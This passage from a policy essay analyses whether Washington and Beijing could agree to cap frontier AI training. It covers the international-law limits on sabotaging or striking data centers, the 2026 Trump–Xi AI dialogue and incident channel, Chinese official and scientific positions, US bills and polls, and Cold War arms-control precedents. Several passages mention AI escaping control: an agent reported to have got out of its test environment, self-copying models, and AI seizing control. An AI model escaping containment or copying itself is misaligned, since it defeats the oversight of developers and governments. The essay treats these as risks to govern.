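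Rehman and his colleagues also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits a bid for total dominance, and that states resisting such a bid are defending themselves. They even say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. Their reply has some force as an argument about fairness, because a coercive threat can still be justified. But it assumes that the rival is seeking dominance. Under MAIM each state decides that for itself, so the threat is still unilateral.

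International law gives less support to the reply. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto that. A state can also defend itself against an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, and some would let a state use force when it has its last chance to prevent an attack.

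Training a model isn't an armed attack, even if the model might later help to carry one out. The last-chance argument is the best one available to a state that fears a rival's superintelligence, but it requires good evidence that the rival intends to attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb, but the Security Council, including the United States, called the raid a clear violation of the UN Charter. One possibility Stokes wants officials to study is a strike on China merely because it is about to reach AGI first. That would be harder to defend than Israel's raid.

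The fear that an AI system will escape control doesn't fit the rules on self-defence either, because no state is planning an attack. A government might plead necessity, which sometimes excuses an unlawful act that averts a grave and imminent danger. But necessity doesn't excuse aggression, so the plea would help more to defend a minor cyber operation than an airstrike. No general rule of international law prohibits espionage. Cyber operations that disrupt computers without physical damage usually fall short of a use of force, though they may violate the other state's sovereignty. The lower steps of MAIM's ladder are therefore the easiest to defend legally, as well as the least likely to start a war.

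Once a war has begun, a data center is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker must also take precautions to spare civilians and may not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with that advantage.

A cluster might train a frontier model on half its chips and serve hospitals and banks with the rest. Such a cluster probably qualifies as a military target if the armed forces use it to plan operations, but the case is much weaker if its only military importance is a superintelligence that might exist next year. Defense.info says that combining commercial and military work on one site becomes a liability once the site contributes meaningfully to military activity. The attacker would also have to count harm to the staff inside and, in many lawyers' view, to the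 patients who would suffer when hospital systems failed. Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, notes that people in the Gulf relied on the systems in the path of Iran's missiles for everyday tasks such as paying utility bills and traffic fines. Building training clusters separately from ordinary cloud services would reduce the harm to civilians, but it would also make the clusters easier to attack lawfully.

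A treaty would strengthen the legal case for some attacks. A state can consent to the use of force on its own territory, and members of MIRI's agreement would consent in advance to "Protective Actions" against forbidden projects. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government objects at the time. A country that never signed would not have given this consent, so members would need the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence to attack it lawfully. A coalition that included both the United States and China might get that approval if Russia, Britain and France didn't veto it. Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike on a country outside the treaty would be unlawful without the Council's approval, unless a court accepted the training run as close to an armed attack.

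Brundage sees a "critical distinction" between a preemptive strike and force that enforces agreed rules, because in the second case the target has broken a known standard. He would start with lesser penalties, such as cutting off chips or imposing sanctions, and say clearly what would trigger each one. The target would then know why it was under attack and how to end the attack, which should make a wider war less likely. MIRI's agreement mostly fits this description, but it also lets any member act alone. If Washington bombed a Chinese cluster on evidence that Beijing rejected, China's leaders would have to decide whether to keep their promise under the agreement not to retaliate.

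## Would Washington and Beijing agree to stop?

A treaty would make an attack on a forbidden cluster easier to justify and might make the attack unnecessary, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to want the treaty. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed that their governments should hold talks and warn each other about serious AI incidents. They haven't agreed to limit training, and neither government has publicly proposed a limit.

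### What the two governments have agreed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A few days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the technology issues the presidents "lightly" discussed at the summit. By July the two governments had announced few details of the talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

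Earlier talks on AI between the two countries also started slowly. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* notes that little further cooperation followed.

The United States and China held the first session of their new AI talks in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. In *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), Global Times quotes China's Commerce Ministry as placing the session under the two countries' trade consultations. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents and that the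 talks left out export controls on chips. Attaching AI to the trade talks brings it before senior officials who meet often. But a dispute over tariffs could hold up the AI talks, and the officials in charge are experts in trade rather than weapons or AI safety.

Xi came to Washington later that week. Afterwards the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese State Council's statement beside the American one. The wording is almost the same, but the Chinese statement uses the term "AI". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government has kept using the old one. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American title doesn't mean that the two governments are discussing how to prevent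 AI far beyond human ability.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained what would count as an incident or how much it would tell the other. The OpenAI agent that got out of its test environment on 20 September would be an obvious case. Reporting the escape quickly might help China look for the same fault in its own systems, but it would also reveal a weakness in a leading American company. China has a poor record of answering in a crisis. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

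Even a communication channel between the two governments that worked perfectly would not limit training. They would use it after something had gone wrong, and either government could keep training larger models without telling the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI "under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which might or might not cover AI.

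Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said American AI laboratories had to keep their lead. China's published account of the meeting doesn't include the military agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observed that neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement would be useful if it reduced the chance of an accidental war, but it doesn't restrict AI training, so a country could require an officer to approve every missile launch and still build a superintelligence.

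In September the two governments had also promised another round of the AI dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's mentions a separate session, so the presidents' conversation may have been the only discussion. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, a caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. If officials did meet, they had not announced any result by early December.

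### What China's government and scientists say

Chinese officials take the risk of losing human control of AI seriously enough to address it in policy. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to stay under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have a similar fear.

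Official Chinese documents recommend testing, monitoring, emergency plans and better law rather than a halt, all while AI spreads through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council set a goal of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A halt that let people keep using existing models would leave much of that plan intact. But China would have to give up training models the size of DeepSeek-V3, which already exceeded MIRI's cap, and the government has shown no interest in doing so.

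On 28 September Guo said that China wanted to keep talking to the United States but also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The Trump administration firmly opposes this approach. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that talks with China must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

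The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments on 23 November to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Beijing could support this more easily than Washington, given China's stated position. MIRI's agreement would fit neither government's position well. Its council of two would contradict China's promise to give developing countries a voice, and Kratsios would see its inspectors as much like global governance.

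People close to the Chinese government have offered more detailed ideas. 玉渊谭天's (Yuyuan Tantian's) *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested three subjects for the November talks. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. Finally, they would bring more countries into the discussion. The second proposal goes beyond the channel announced in September because it would penalise a government for failing to report an incident.

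A few weeks later Gilad Abiri, in a Caixin essay (2026), proposed that the talks turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Testing before release is probably the closest subject to training in which both sides have shown some interest. But it happens after training ends, and a company could use a dangerous model internally without ever releasing it.

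Some eminent Chinese scientists would go much further. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025 both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement is close to MIRI's aim, but it includes no FLOP limit or means of enforcement.

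It is hard to tell how much influence these scientists have. In June 2024, Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work, but the government hasn't adopted the ban Yao supports. Chinese companies' goals also conflict with the ban. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence. Stokes's description of China's aims as "messy" seems about right.

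Scholars at Fudan University describe AI risk as a shared problem that may "transcend bilateral geopolitical interests". Tian (2026) reports in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and warned against an AI "Iron Curtain". Together, the two phrases suggest that Beijing wants both cooperation and an end to American restrictions, and may see them as the same thing.

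### Why Beijing might suspect an American proposal

A halt in late 2026 would leave the United States with better models than China and about nine times as many chips. In the 2023 initiative, the Chinese government condemned the use of "technological monopolies" to hold other countries back, and its officials could see a training cap as a way to preserve an American monopoly in the name of safety. They have also watched Washington tighten its controls while speaking of cooperation. The new rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

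American officials sometimes give China more reason for distrust. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that the AI talks served American security because they showed where China was going. She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", as Chow quotes her. Any intelligence service would think this way, and Chinese spies would presumably use the talks for the same purpose. But a Chinese official who read her remarks would be less willing to let American inspectors into Chinese data centers.

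China would also have to trust the United States to stay in an agreement. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and, after accusing Russia of cheating, from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. A future president could do the same with an AI agreement. Because the United States has more chips, it would also have the shorter breakout time.

These objections are serious, but China's interest in a halt depends on whether it expects to catch up without one. If Chinese leaders think their own chip factories will close the gap by the 2030s, a freeze now would lock in a disadvantage they expect to be temporary. If they accept Parrack's argument that the American advantage in computing power will matter more as AI takes over AI research, they should expect to fall further behind, and a halt would protect them. The widening gap between American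 and Chinese models in the autumn of 2026 may therefore have made a halt slightly more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington.

Washington could make an offer more credible by relaxing some chip controls or stopping some American training before asking China to do anything. Either step would be more convincing than an assurance that the proposal isn't meant to hold China back.

### What Congress and the public would accept

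Trump has been reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead, though *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that his officials were discussing them with China at the same time. Members of Congress have been more willing to regulate. As of 4 December 2026, they had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and arrange for frontier models to be tested, without overriding stronger state laws.

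| Proposal | Power to block a dangerous model | Power to limit the growth of capabilities | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Yes | Only by blocking models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Yes | Only by blocking models | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes | Yes | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for some harm to outsiders |

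The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a halt would require, because a regulator that can limit how fast capabilities grow could in principle set the limit at zero. The bill also has one Republican backer. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI keeps improving at the pace METR has measured, the regulator might begin by overseeing systems very different from those the bill was written for.

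None of the three is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Trump could veto any that passes, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. A formal treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate. A president could sign a less formal executive agreement without the Senate's approval, as Obama did with Iran, but the next president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Obama's. Without a domestic law, the government would have little power to make American companies obey a training cap.

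Voters might support one. Three polls asked Americans about slowing AI in different ways:

| Poll | Favoured slowing or restricting AI | Favoured speed |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 72% wanted development to slow down | 8% |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | 80% wanted safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly | 9% |
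| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proved safe, or ever | 5% |

The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for tighter control of AI and may have chosen their questions to favor it. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China, has no such motive, and its result was the most lopsided of the three polls.

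But these polls predate the models of 2026, and pollsters didn't ask whether people would still want to slow down if China carried on. People can also support caution in a survey without giving anything up. Politicians have to consider whether voters would care about the issue as much as prices or jobs, and whether opponents could portray a vote for a halt as a surrender to China.

The Chinese government may face less public pressure to stop than the American government. In an Ipsos survey cited by Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents tend to be richer and more urban than the population as a whole, so the true difference could be smaller. Beijing can also impose an unpopular policy more easily than Washington can.

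### A failed agreement and a successful one

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the United Nations, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. Its inspectors would be free to go anywhere, and no great power would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs after the system was working.

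Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: banning and destroying the bombs first and arranging controls later. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent. Stalin was already building a bomb and tested it in August 1949. Baruch's plan would have required him to stop immediately and open a very secretive country to foreigners, while the Americans kept their weapons for the time being and would always know how to build more.

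The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited missile defences, also had an unpromising start. When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested such limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was indignant at the idea of restricting defensive weapons. Over the next five years, the Soviet Union caught up in the number of long-range missiles, so a freeze no longer left it behind. The United States started building its own defence, after the Senate came within one vote of stopping it. Soviet leaders now faced an expensive race in a technology the Americans were better at. Both sides also had reason to doubt that the defences would work.

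Compliance was simple to check because a missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build, and the United States and the Soviet Union could watch for them by satellite without letting in inspectors. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983, American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the Soviet government eventually admitted was illegal.

| | Baruch Plan | ABM Treaty | MIRI's agreement |
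|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the rivals | One had the bomb | Rough equality in missiles | United States months ahead, with far more chips |
| What they would give up | Soviet programme at once, American bombs later | Defences that neither had built on a large scale | Bigger models, for both at once |
| Means of checking | Inspectors everywhere | Satellites | Inspectors, chip tracking, satellites and informers |
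| Outcome | Never adopted | Lasted 30 years | No government has proposed it |

MIRI's agreement has a better sequence than Baruch's plan because both countries would stop at the same time. The Americans would keep their best models, but China already has models that are only months behind, whereas Stalin had no bomb at all. The need for inspectors is the larger obstacle. A looser ban, covering only sites large enough for satellites to find, would be much more like the ABM Treaty and easier to sign, because satellites could check compliance in place of inspectors.

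The superpowers could agree to the ABM Treaty without trusting each other or wanting the same kind of world, because each had concluded that an unlimited race in missile defences would leave it worse off. For AI, the equivalent would be for leaders in both capitals to doubt that they could control a superintelligence even if they built it first. Xi's repeated remarks about human control and Bessent's interest in uncontrollable agents are small signs of such doubt, but neither government behaves as if winning the race would be dangerous.

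The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and left in June 2002, because it wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia was by then too weak to make it reconsider. In an AI agreement between unequal powers, the stronger one would also be tempted to leave, and six months is long enough for several large training runs.

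### From an incident channel to a training cap

The two governments have roughly followed the early part of MIRI's staged plan, though not in order and presumably not on purpose.

| Step in the plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration, with a promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Separate statements about human control; no announced promise on cyberattacks |
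| Each country tracks its own chips | Partial American records from export controls; no joint standard |
| Secure channels between officials | Agreed in September, but without published rules |
| Yearly exchange about the most consequential AI systems | Bessent expects to compare testing methods |
| Notice of large training runs | Nothing announced |
| Negotiated limits and trials of ways to check them | Nothing announced |
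| Full agreement | Nothing announced |

The promise on cyberattacks may be the hardest of the early steps, because it would be difficult to prove who had broken it and both countries already prepare such attacks. Making the incident channel work should be easier. Officials could agree on a short list of events to report, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's computers, and set a deadline of perhaps a day. By 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

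Notice of large training runs would be the first step that deals with training itself. Washington and Beijing might start at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that California's SB 53 already uses to identify frontier models. A run would take about 23 days to reach that threshold on 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, so notice at the start would give the other side about three weeks to ask questions. Daley's doubts about whether rivals would warn each other apply here too. But notice wouldn't require either country to slow down, and it would show whether each was willing to tell the other anything about training.

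The two governments could then turn the threshold for notice into a cap. They could set it near the current frontier at first, where violations would be easiest to see, and lower it as inspections improved. MIRI's figure of 10^24 FLOP is one hundredth of the notice threshold suggested here, so reaching it would take many rounds of negotiation, and the most dangerous models would remain legal in the meantime.

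Cold War arms control moved slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents. They signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, nine years after the hotline. At that pace, a channel agreed in 2026 would lead to a training cap in 2035. Lifland and Scher both expect AI to be doing most AI research well before then.

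Some of the steps can happen in parallel. Engineers from both countries could test power meters and chip records at one data center in each while diplomats argued about the channel, and Congress could require a register of American clusters without asking China. Governments also move faster after a scare. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline within eight months of the missile crisis. An AI incident that did serious damage in both countries might do more for a treaty than years of talks, or it might equally lead each government to blame the other.

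Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "is not going to be implemented tomorrow". Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they published a definition of an incident there, or promised to tell each other about their largest training runs, they would be one step further along MIRI's list but would still have to negotiate limits.
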